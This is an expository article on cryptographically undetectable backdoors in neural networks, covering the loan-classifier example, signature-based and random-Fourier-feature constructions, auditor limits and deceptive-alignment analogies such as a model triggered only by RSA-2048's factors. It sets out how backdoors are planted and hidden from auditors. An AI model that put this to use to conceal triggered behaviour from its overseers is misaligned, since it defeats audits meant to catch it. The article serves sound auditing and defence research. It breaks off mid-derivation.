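# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors in neural networks and what they mean for auditing models from the inside

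## Backdoors, auditors and the meaning of undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that allows anyone who knows a secret to change the model's output at will. The trigger is the input, or change to an input, that activates the backdoor, and the backdoor key is the secret needed to produce triggers. An auditor is anyone, with any tools, who examines a model to decide whether it has a backdoor. For years, researchers published ways to plant backdoors, others published detectors that caught them, and new attacks then evaded those detectors. Nobody knew whether attackers or auditors would eventually win.

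In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings an auditor cannot detect a backdoor. This holds for every kind of model if the auditor can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs, and for two simple kinds of neural network even if the auditor can read all of the model's internals. Both results depend on assumptions that cryptographers trust but have not proved, and on a particular meaning of "undetectable".

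### The bank and the loan classifier

In the 2022 paper's example, a bank wants a loan classifier but lacks the means to train one, so it hires a company that Goldwasser and colleagues call Snoogle. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank tests it on held-back applications with known answers and finds it as accurate as Snoogle claimed.

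That test measures average accuracy on the kinds of applications the bank usually receives, but it reveals almost nothing about rare inputs. Suppose Snoogle has built the classifier so that any application can be approved after a very slight change, perhaps only to the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, in which it uses its key to work out which digits to alter so that the bank lends them the money.

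*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a tax authority buys a fraud-screening model. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that always passes filings from a fixed list of favoured people, or one that lets anybody's filing pass if, for instance, the street address is abbreviated in a particular way. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 are of the second kind, since the key works on essentially any input.

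The bank would naturally look inside the network next. A neural network consists of artificial neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron with weights $w$ and incoming numbers $x$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input. A pathway is a chain of neurons, from layer to layer, through which some feature of the input affects the final output. An auditor with the full network has every weight and can compute the activations for any input she chooses. But without the trigger, she may never see the activations that a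 triggered input produces.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues start their definition from an honest training algorithm, Train. Train draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ that maps each input to $+1$ or $-1$ (for example, approve or deny). It also uses random numbers, so two honest runs on the same data will generally return different networks.

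A backdoor is then a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, is itself a training algorithm: it has the same access to data as Train, but returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a key $\mathsf{bk}$. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a new input $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The modified input $x'$ lies within a small fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$, and the classifier gives the two inputs opposite answers. The formal definition requires this for every $x$ in a specified set of inputs. In a variant for models that output a number between $-1$ and $1$, the key holder chooses either extreme, and Activate changes the input so that the output is close to it. In the loan story, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, before delivery, and runs Activate for each paying customer.

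To keep the backdoor hidden, Goldwasser and colleagues add the requirement that no efficient algorithm can tell Backdoor's classifiers from Train's. Backdoor must therefore produce accurate classifiers if Train does, since otherwise the bank could tell them apart by testing their accuracy. Triggered inputs must also be vanishingly rare under $\mathcal{D}$. The requirement covers only the classifiers Backdoor outputs, so Backdoor does not have to work the way Train does.

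The requirement compares two populations of models: everything Train might return, with the associated probabilities, and everything Backdoor might return. It does not pass judgement on any single network. The very same list of weights could come out of either algorithm, and whether a given copy "has a backdoor" may then come down to whether somebody holds a key to it. (This is easy to forget, because an auditor nearly always has one model in front of her and wants a verdict on that one.)

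It also follows that "undetectable" always means "undetectable relative to a particular Train". The clean models used for comparison make up the clean reference distribution. A trainer who can define this distribution broadly can make a conspicuous backdoor count as undetectable. Researchers do not agree on what the distribution should be for pretrained networks.

### How much better than guessing

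An auditor's options depend first on her access to the model. In the black-box setting, she chooses inputs and observes outputs. In the white-box setting, she gets the complete description of the model, including its weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because an auditor who has the weights can also run any query she likes. The bank's accuracy check is weaker than an audit in either setting, because it measures only average performance on ordinary data.

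Her success is measured by her advantage. Write $A$ for the auditor's procedure (a "distinguisher", in the proofs) and let $A = 1$ mean that it outputs "backdoored". Then

$$\text{advantage} = \Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big|,$$

where the probabilities run over the random choices in training and in the audit. A detector that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has advantage 0.02. If a fair coin decides which kind of model it receives, it answers correctly 51% of the time. A detector that flags everything catches every backdoored model and has advantage 0, which is why a detection rate on its own means nothing.

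Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable only if every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter $n$, which sets the scale of the construction. Even an audit that takes $n^{10}$ steps counts as efficient, but one that takes $2^n$ steps does not. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^2$ is not, even though it is only about 0.000015 at $n = 256$.

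The line between negligible and non-negligible advantages matters because even small non-negligible advantages add up over many independent samples. Suppose the detector with advantage 0.02 tests 2,500 models from a supplier who either backdoors all of them, independently, or none. The expected difference between the shares it flags in the two cases is about two standard errors, which is decent evidence. With a negligible advantage, no polynomial number of models is enough. A bank that buys a single classifier has only one sample, so an advantage of 0.02 is close to useless to it, whether or not a cryptographer would call that advantage negligible.

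Later constructions do not all meet the stricter standard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that an efficient auditor can gain an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ against its backdoor, where $n$ here is the number of inputs to the network's first layer and $m$ the smaller number of outputs. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the layer compresses more, but only polynomially. With a million inputs and a hundred outputs, it is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) rests on an assumption under which the advantage tends to zero as the dimension grows, at no stated rate. Three existing detectors run against that paper's backdoored image classifiers had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to 56% correct in the coin-flip game. Because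 this result covers only three programs at particular network sizes, it neither confirms nor contradicts a theorem about all efficient auditors in the limit.

There is a further distinction, between auditors with limited computing power and auditors without limits. The total variation distance between two distributions with densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_0, \rho_1) = \tfrac12 \int |\rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x)|\,dx,$$

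and it equals the largest advantage that any auditor could reach with unlimited computation. If it is tiny, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, and faster computers will hardly help. Computational undetectability is compatible with a large distance. The two populations may differ a great deal, so long as nobody can find the difference in reasonable time. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* makes the comparison with dice: a loaded die gives itself away after enough rolls, but mathematicians can construct pairs of distributions that differ in important ways and are still extremely hard to tell apart. One of the 2022 backdoors uses a cloud of random points in many dimensions that looks round from every direction except one, from which it is striped. An auditor with unlimited time could try all the directions.

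### Why a proof can cover auditors nobody has met

Cryptographers prove undetectability with a reduction, because ruling out detection methods one at a time would be hopeless. A reduction is a recipe for turning any successful auditor into a solver for some problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. That belief is called the hardness assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for one of their white-box backdoors involves two training algorithms, one honest and one backdooring. The honest algorithm fills the network's first layer with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and trains only the last layer. The backdooring algorithm does the same, except that it draws the first-layer numbers from a rigged distribution that depends on the key.

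Suppose that Alice, an auditor, can tell the two kinds of network apart, and that Bob has a batch of numbers and wants to know whether they are Gaussian or rigged. Bob puts his numbers into the first layer of a network, trains the last layer in the usual way and sends the result to Alice. He has run exactly the honest algorithm if the numbers were Gaussian, and exactly the backdooring algorithm if they were rigged, even though he doesn't know the key. He can therefore use Alice's answer about the network as his answer about the numbers, with the same advantage as hers. Training the last layer takes polynomial time, so if Alice is efficient, Bob is too.

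But cryptographers believe Bob's problem is hard. Earlier work shows that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, solving these problems means finding how short the shortest steps between grid points are. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. If they are hard, Bob cannot exist, so Alice cannot exist either.

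Bob can use Alice however she works, as long as she finishes in polynomial time. She might compute statistics of the weights, train a second network to classify networks, or trace pathways neuron by neuron. The argument therefore also applies to mechanistic audits, which examine a model's weights and activations to look for the parts that produce a behaviour, when the model is one of the networks that the proof covers.

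The conclusion depends on the assumption, and it is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as $n$ grows but does not directly give a safe size for any particular network. Experiments can't fill that gap very well. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements this construction in ordinary numerical Python and reports statistical tests on weights and outputs, which found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. The paper does not reproduce the hardness reduction, and unless otherwise noted its tests used a sampler that only approximates the rigged distribution. The work is decent evidence that ordinary tools suffice to build the backdoor, but weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because one that was merely well hidden would also pass a handful of tests.

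### Four jobs that share the word "detect"

The definition above covers the task of deciding whether a given model has a backdoor. People also use "detect" for at least three other tasks, and a proof that one task is impossible does not necessarily apply to the others.

Establishing that a model contains a backdoor is a different job from finding the trigger, though practical detectors often combine the two. Neural Cleanse, one of the programs that Choudhary and colleagues tested, searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs into each of the model's output classes, and flags the model if some class needs a suspiciously small one. It tries to reconstruct a trigger to establish that a backdoor exists. But in the 2022 construction from digital signatures, someone who reads the network may well see that it contains a backdoor and still be unable to produce a trigger.

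If clean models have no triggers, an efficient method for finding triggers would also distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because it would find triggers only in the backdoored ones. Undetectability would therefore rule out such a method. If clean models do have inputs that behave like triggers, this argument fails, and finding such an input does not show whether anyone planted it.

An auditor's third job is to decide, given the model and an input that has just arrived, whether that input is activating a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this version because the 2022 results make detection without an input impossible in general. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls detection with an input dynamic and detection without one static. The bank is better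 off with dynamic detection, since a customer of Snoogle's has to submit a triggered application to get the loan.

The last job, removing a backdoor, does not require detecting it. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to handwashing, an analogy they borrow from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there are none. They prove that models can be cleaned in a similar way when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

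### Planted backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

Neural networks make odd mistakes even when no one has tampered with them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it, and researchers have found such examples for classifiers of all kinds. A loan application altered to trigger Snoogle's backdoor also fits that description, which raises the question of what the backdoor adds.

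Goldwasser and colleagues give four reasons why planted backdoors matter even though classifiers already have natural adversarial examples. Even if Train were guaranteed to return classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a classifier that looks the same to every efficient auditor but has an adversarial example next to every input. Exploiting a planted adversarial example requires the key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural one. Checking that the supplier ran the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data does not rule out a backdoor, because the supplier can plant one by rigging only the random numbers used in training. The change to the input can also be far smaller. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, a planted example needs a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$, for a small $\varepsilon$ that the trainer chooses, while a natural one needs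 roughly $\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, that is 10 against 100, ignoring constants.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse how well someone without the key could produce adversarial examples by ordinary means. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the backdoor built on the striped distribution, an outsider can efficiently produce better ones than the key holder can. The backdoor is still undetectable. Undetectability implies that the outsider's method must work about equally well on clean networks of the same type, because otherwise it would serve as a detector. The weakness therefore exists even without the backdoor, and in that construction the key gives Snoogle less of an advantage than the loan story suggests. Bogdanov and colleagues respond by measuring a backdoor's strength as a ratio that compares the best any efficient outsider can do with what the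 key holder can do. The key gives its holder a power that nobody else has only when this ratio exceeds 1.

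## Backdoors that can be seen but not triggered

One of the 2022 backdoors leaves the original classifier unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues attach a second circuit that checks the same input for a rare pattern. If the pattern is present, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with one that the pattern's maker has chosen. They begin with a simple version in which anyone who inspects the network can make the pattern, then use a digital signature to prevent this.

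### A checksum that anyone can forge

A checksum is a short value computed from a longer string, like the last digits of a bank account number, which expose most typing errors. In the simple version, the checksum depends only on the signs of the input's $d$ coordinates. Write each sign as a bit, 1 for non-negative and 0 for negative, and divide the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The dishonest trainer also picks a random string of $n$ bits, $v_1, \dots, v_n$. An input passes the checksum if every group's parity equals the corresponding bit:

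$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i\Big),$$

where $\bigoplus$ takes the parity and $\bigwedge$ means that all $n$ conditions must hold. A switch at the end of the network outputs the original classifier's answer if the checksum fails. If it holds, the switch outputs the sign of one coordinate chosen in advance, $x_{\text{out}}$.

To make a trigger, Snoogle (the dishonest supplier in the loan example) gives $x_{\text{out}}$ the sign of the answer it wants, then flips one other sign in every group whose parity is wrong. This changes the signs of at most $n + 1$ coordinates and leaves their absolute values the same.

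An input that nobody has prepared almost never passes. Each parity matches its random bit with probability one half, so all $n$ match with probability $2^{-n}$. For a 64-bit checksum, that is about one input in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A bank that sent the model a billion queries a second for a year would have roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting a trigger.

Even this crude backdoor is black-box undetectable. Until a query passes the checksum, the backdoored classifier answers exactly as the clean one would, so an auditor who makes $q$ queries has an advantage of at most $q/2^n$ in telling them apart. This bound needs no hardness assumption, because more computing power doesn't help an auditor whose queries have revealed nothing about the backdoor.

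Anyone who inspects the network can read the groups and the string $v$ from its circuit and make triggers by the same recipe. Triggered inputs also reveal the secret. An observer who knows the groups can find all of $v$ from a single triggered loan application, because its parities are $v$. If she doesn't know the groups, each condition is still a linear equation in the sign bits (in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$), and she can solve for both the groups and $v$ after collecting roughly $d$ sufficiently varied triggers. Some of Snoogle's customers could therefore pool their applications and start selling triggers themselves.

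### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The checksum fails because the information that lets the network check a trigger also lets a reader make one. Digital signatures separate these two abilities. Phone makers use them for software updates. Every phone can check that an update is genuine, but taking a phone apart does not reveal how to sign a fake update.

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, which can be public. Sign uses $\mathsf{sk}$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. Verify takes $\mathsf{vk}$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects.

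The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. An efficient forger who has $\mathsf{vk}$ and can request signatures on any messages she likes must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that she has not already received. "Strongly" means that even a second valid signature on a message she has already seen signed counts as a forgery.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model's input as a string of $d$ bits in three parts: a long part $w$, a single bit $y$, and $n$ bits with room for a signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the original model, the backdoored one is

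$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is $\mathsf{sk}$, which appears nowhere in the network. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to 0 for an output of $+1$ ("approve") or to 1 for $-1$ ("deny"), signs the pair $(w, y)$, and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits of the input. At most $n + 1$ bits change, so the new input lies within Euclidean distance $\sqrt{n+1}$ of the old one.

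The signature covers both $w$ and $y$, so changing either makes it invalid. A customer can't paste it into a friend's application or turn an approval into a denial.

The construction needs inputs, such as images, with enough room to hide a signature. Common signatures take up hundreds or thousands of bits, and a loan application with five short fields has too few digits that could be changed without anyone noticing.

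### What the proof guarantees

The theorem shows that if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that past triggers do not help an observer make new ones. Snoogle, the malicious trainer, can attach the signature-checking circuit to a finished classifier of any type without access to the training data.

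Such signatures exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Their existence is a weaker assumption than the hardness of lattice problems, so an auditor has even less reason to expect it to be false.

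The proof of black-box undetectability shows that an auditor who could detect the backdoor through queries could be used to forge signatures. Suppose Alice can tell clean models from backdoored ones by querying them. Carol, who has a verification key but no signing key, trains an honest classifier, attaches a verification circuit containing her key, and lets Alice query the result. The clean and backdoored models give the same answer to any query without a valid signature, so Alice's advantage in telling them apart can't exceed the probability that one of her queries contains a valid signature. If one does, Carol can use that signature as her forgery.

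Carol can still play her part if Alice is given the whole network, because Carol built it without the signing key and has nothing to hide from her. So even an auditor who reads every weight cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, except with negligible probability. Having the original classifier for comparison would not help her. She may know that such inputs exist, since Snoogle could produce an approved version of every application, and still be unable to find one.

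This is a strong guarantee, but it is not white-box undetectability. Alice can probably tell that the network came from Backdoor by looking for the verification circuit.

### Why seeing triggers does not help

Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples of their own, so most models could not satisfy a definition of non-replicability that ruled out finding any new one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare two observers. One has the backdoored model and can request triggered versions of polynomially many inputs, choosing each input after seeing the previous results. The other has only the model.

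Each observer tries to produce two inputs that lie within the permitted distance $\gamma$ of each other but receive different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, some efficient observer without her privileges succeeds as often as she does, up to a negligible difference. The customer may not use a purchased trigger as the altered input in her pair, because she could then succeed by pairing it with an untriggered neighbour and presenting the pair as new.

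In the proof, the second observer impersonates Snoogle. She generates her own pair of keys, replaces the network's verification key with hers, and runs the customer's procedure on the altered network. Whenever the procedure needs a triggered input, she signs one herself. Eventually it outputs a pair of inputs. The altered input in that pair can't contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so the pair must exploit a weakness in the underlying classifier. It will therefore also work on the original backdoored model. So buying triggered inputs from Snoogle gives the customer no advantage over the second observer.

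The guarantee is strongest when Train produces perfectly robust classifiers. The only adversarial examples are then the planted ones, and nobody without the key can efficiently find a new one, however many triggers they have already seen. With an ordinary classifier, an outsider may still be able to fool the model by the usual methods, and the theorem guarantees only that seeing Snoogle's triggers won't make her better at it.

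### A lock in plain view

Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide the verification circuit from someone who reads the network, but it doesn't have to make the network much deeper. Any circuit made of simple logical operations can be turned into a neural network of the same depth. To keep the verification shallow, they use a new signature that includes a full record of the steps Verify would have taken on the old one. The network then only has to check many small steps in parallel, each involving a few bits, and confirm that all of them are correct. If the original network has more than a certain constant number of layers, adding the backdoor doesn't increase its depth. For one family of lattice-based signatures, four layers are enough.

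They suspect that the lattice-based version looks more like an ordinarily trained network, but could not prove it. An auditor who traces pathways might find a block that reads exact bits of the input, produces the same result for every input she tries, and controls a switch that can override the classifier. It is hard to see why honest training would produce such a block. Most natural versions of the circuit also survive further training, so the block would remain if the bank fine-tuned the model before auditing it.

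Once the auditor has found the circuit, she also has the verification key. She still can't make a trigger, but she can recognise one by running Verify on incoming applications, which would show her which applicants got their triggers from Snoogle.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make its workings hard to read, is an obvious way to hide the circuit, but they note that its standard guarantee is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable.

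### Signatures in images

The 2022 paper proves theorems but does not run the construction. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra tried it on image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's colour values, where a person can't see the change. The message contained the image's true label. If the signature was valid, the verifier moved the classifier's top score to a wrong label.

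On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the clean classifier was 92.26% accurate. Accuracy fell to 0.80% on images with a valid signature in the right place. On the larger images of ImageNet, it fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. With the message and signature in the wrong pixels, accuracy stayed at the clean level.

These numbers mostly confirm that the software does what the construction requires. The signature verifier is a separate block attached to an image classifier whose weights are untouched, and an auditor who opened the package would find it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the backdoor can be hidden from such an auditor.

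The widely used Ed25519 signature has 512 bits and fits easily into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. A Dilithium2 signature, designed to resist quantum computers, has about 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger images in ImageNet. Decoding it from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest classifier took to process a clean image. This ratio was lower for larger classifiers, and the researchers suggest that parallel decoding would reduce it further.

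A slowdown like that could help reveal the backdoor, because the verifier has to check every image for a signature, including clean ones. Unlike the formal black-box auditor, who sees only outputs, a real customer can also measure response times. A bank that compared the model's response times with those of a similar clean model might become suspicious long before it found a trigger. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover response times.

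The trigger is also fragile. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can supply the raw image, and a single misplaced pixel kept the backdoor from activating. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that damaged data can be recovered, could make the signature version less fragile.

Ngo and colleagues also propose three protective uses for the same mechanism. In watermarking, the owner prepares images with deliberately wrong labels, which the model reproduces only when the query includes valid signatures. This lets a third party check who owns a stolen copy. In a test with 100 such images, accuracy on the planted labels was 100% with the signatures, but without them it was 14% for the CIFAR-10 model and 0% for the ImageNet model. In user authentication, the model gives useful answers only to people with a valid key. Without one, accuracy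 dropped to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer's copy its own set of planted labels. In a simulation with 100 customers, every copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other customer's.

All three protective uses depend on the adversary having only query access, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who has the whole package can look for the verifier and remove it, just as the bank could remove Snoogle's. These uses also complicate an auditor's job. A signature check inside a model no longer proves bad intent, because the supplier can say it is a watermark.

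### The factors of RSA-2048

AI safety researchers had already discussed a model whose bad behaviour testers can't trigger. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits the example to Paul Christiano, also a co-author of the 2024 work on backdoor defence. In adversarial training, a second system (the adversary) searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes that was published as part of a factoring challenge. Candidate factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but nobody had found the right ones when the essay appeared. The adversary could understand the model completely and still never produce an input that makes it misbehave. If someone published the factors years later, the model might read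 them and misbehave.

(A group of Chinese researchers has since claimed a first factorisation of an "RSA-2048 integer" on a quantum computer. *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?*, a commentary on the claim, points out that they factored a different number, chosen so that its two primes were almost identical. In one case the primes differ by 6. Anyone can factor such a number by adding 9, taking the square root, and then adding and subtracting 3.)

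Like the signature backdoor, the factoring lock has triggers that are easy to check but hard to make. But it is far more replicable, because once one factorisation is published, anyone can trigger it. It also doesn't need a key holder, since the model can be built without anyone knowing the factors of RSA-2048, while Snoogle has to know its signing key to sell triggers.

The essay generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. With RSA-2048, the auditor knows that a trigger exists, because mathematicians have proved that the number is not prime. But a model might instead misbehave only on an input that a standard scrambling function, such as SHA-512, turns into a string of zeros. Such an input probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so an auditor who finds this check cannot be certain that the bad behaviour could ever occur.

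### Finding the lock and finding what opens it

An auditor who hasn't been given the trigger usually tries to elicit hidden behaviour by searching for inputs that produce it. Ngo and colleagues cite two later works that build cryptographic backdoors into language models, where the auditor would search over prompts. If the hidden behaviour requires a valid signature in the prompt, searching for a working prompt means trying to forge a signature, whether a person types the prompts or an optimiser generates them using the model's weights. An auditor whose search fails has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model contains such a backdoor.

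*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests letting the adversary describe a bad input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is after deployment, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it receives one. Both estimates are hard to make. The overseer can't generate examples that fit the description, so she has to predict the model's behaviour by understanding its mechanism. A mechanistic audit might still provide these estimates, even when finding such an input is impossible.

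With the signature circuit, the auditor can also activate the backdoor by editing the model's internal values. She finds the value that records whether Verify accepted, sets it to "accept", and runs the model on an ordinary application. The output now follows the bit $y$, so she can see what the backdoor does without forging a signature. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inputs to the unmodified model.

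Bypassing a backdoor's trigger check may not reveal the hidden response. A designer could encrypt the response and make the trigger supply the decryption key, so a model forced past the check without the trigger would output nonsense. This method can also produce false alarms. For instance, a harmless model may contain a part that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and the model could look hostile if someone connected that part directly to its output.

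How much this matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. The bank only needs to decide whether to accept Snoogle's model, and an unexplained signature verifier is enough reason to reject it. An investigator who has to find out what the hidden behaviour was, or which applicants it was meant for, may need the key or a trigger that someone has already used.

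## Backdoors hidden in random weights

An auditor who reads the weights can find a signature circuit because honest training would not produce one. For their white-box backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues rig the random numbers that fill the network's first layer instead of adding a circuit. This gives the key holder control of the layer, but no efficient algorithm can tell the rigged numbers from honestly generated ones.

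### A network that trains only its last layer

Their main construction uses random Fourier features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit has a weight vector $g$, whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and a phase $p$, a random number between 0 and 1. For an input $x$, the unit outputs

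$$\varphi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + p)\big).$$

The cosine completes a full cycle each time $\langle g, x\rangle + p$ grows by 1, so only the fractional part of that number affects its value. Training leaves $g$ and $p$ fixed and sets only the output weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$. The classifier outputs the sign of $\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$.

Untrained units are useful because their outputs can be combined to measure how similar two inputs are. The product of a unit's outputs on $x$ and $x'$, averaged over many units, is close to $\tfrac12 e^{-2\pi^2\|x-x'\|^2}$. This is about one half for inputs that nearly coincide and almost zero for inputs far apart. A weighted sum of cosines can therefore replace a method that compares inputs pair by pair and needs much more computation.

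The backdoor works with any efficient method of training the output weights, including those designed to make a classifier provably robust to small changes in its input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers may resist adversarial examples better than networks trained in the standard way.

### Drawing the weights around a key

Snoogle first chooses the backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$, a vector with as many coordinates as the input. It picks $k$ coordinates at random, fills them with a random vector of length $2\sqrt{k}$, and sets the rest to zero. For an input with $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates and $k = 10$, the key changes ten coordinates and has length 6.3.

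Next it draws the weight vectors. For an honest $g$, the inner product $\langle g, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $2\sqrt{k}$. Snoogle in effect draws honest vectors and keeps only those whose inner product with the key is very close to a half-integer, such as $-2.5$, $0.5$ or $7.5$. The weights on the other $d-k$ coordinates remain ordinary Gaussian numbers. The vectors it keeps lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

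Snoogle then draws the phases and trains the output weights exactly as an honest trainer would. To activate the backdoor, it adds the key to the input, giving $x' = x + \mathsf{bk}$.

If $\langle g, x\rangle + p$ has fractional part 0.10 for some loan application $x$, a single unit outputs $\cos(2\pi \times 0.10) = 0.81$. If $\langle g, \mathsf{bk}\rangle = 7.5$, adding the key moves the cosine through seven full cycles, which change nothing, and half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The output becomes $-0.81$. If the product is 7.52 instead, the output is $-0.73$, which is still close to a perfect reversal.

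The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum also changes sign, apart from a small error. If the output weights form a vector of length 1 and every product lies within $\eta$ of a half-integer, this error is at most $2\pi\eta\sqrt{m}$. The classifier's decision flips whenever the original sum was further from zero than this bound. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves the sum for every input at least some minimum distance from zero, which may shrink polynomially as the network grows, and they choose $\eta$ small enough to keep the bound below that distance. They note that Snoogle could use ordinary adversarial methods on inputs even closer to the boundary.

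The key reverses the classifier's answer. If the bank would have approved a customer's loan, it would reject the loan after the customer adds the key. Adding the key twice restores the original answer, because two half-cycles make a full cycle. With the signature backdoor, Snoogle can choose the answer.

Snoogle cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The undetectability guarantee holds even if Snoogle hands over those numbers and the training data, so proving that it ran the right algorithm on the right data doesn't protect against a backdoor unless someone also certifies that the random numbers were chosen honestly.

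### Continuous Learning With Errors

The proof requires the pancakes to be indistinguishable from a Gaussian cloud. This rests on a variant of Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem about solving linear equations with slightly wrong answers. Suppose the secret is the pair $(3, 5)$ and all arithmetic is modulo 17, so only remainders after division by 17 count. For the coefficients $(2, 4)$, the correct answer is 26, or 9 modulo 17, but the solver receives 10. For $(1, 6)$, the correct answer is 16, but the solver receives 15. School algebra would find the secret if the answers were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when they contain errors and there are hundreds of unknowns.

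Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. In their version, called CLWE, the secret is a vector $s$ in $n$ dimensions. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ and a number

$$z = \langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which $z$ is just a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to 0 gives Gaussian pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this by keeping those whose $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$, since half-integers make the cosines flip.

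Bruna and colleagues show that an efficient solver for CLWE would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The main step starts with a point $t$ near a lattice, and the aim is to find the closest lattice point. Write $t = u + r$, where $u$ is that lattice point and $r$ the unknown offset. Every lattice has a dual, a second lattice whose vectors have whole-number inner products with all points of the first. For any dual vector $y$,

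$$\langle y, t\rangle = \langle y, u\rangle + \langle y, r\rangle \equiv \langle y, r\rangle \pmod 1,$$

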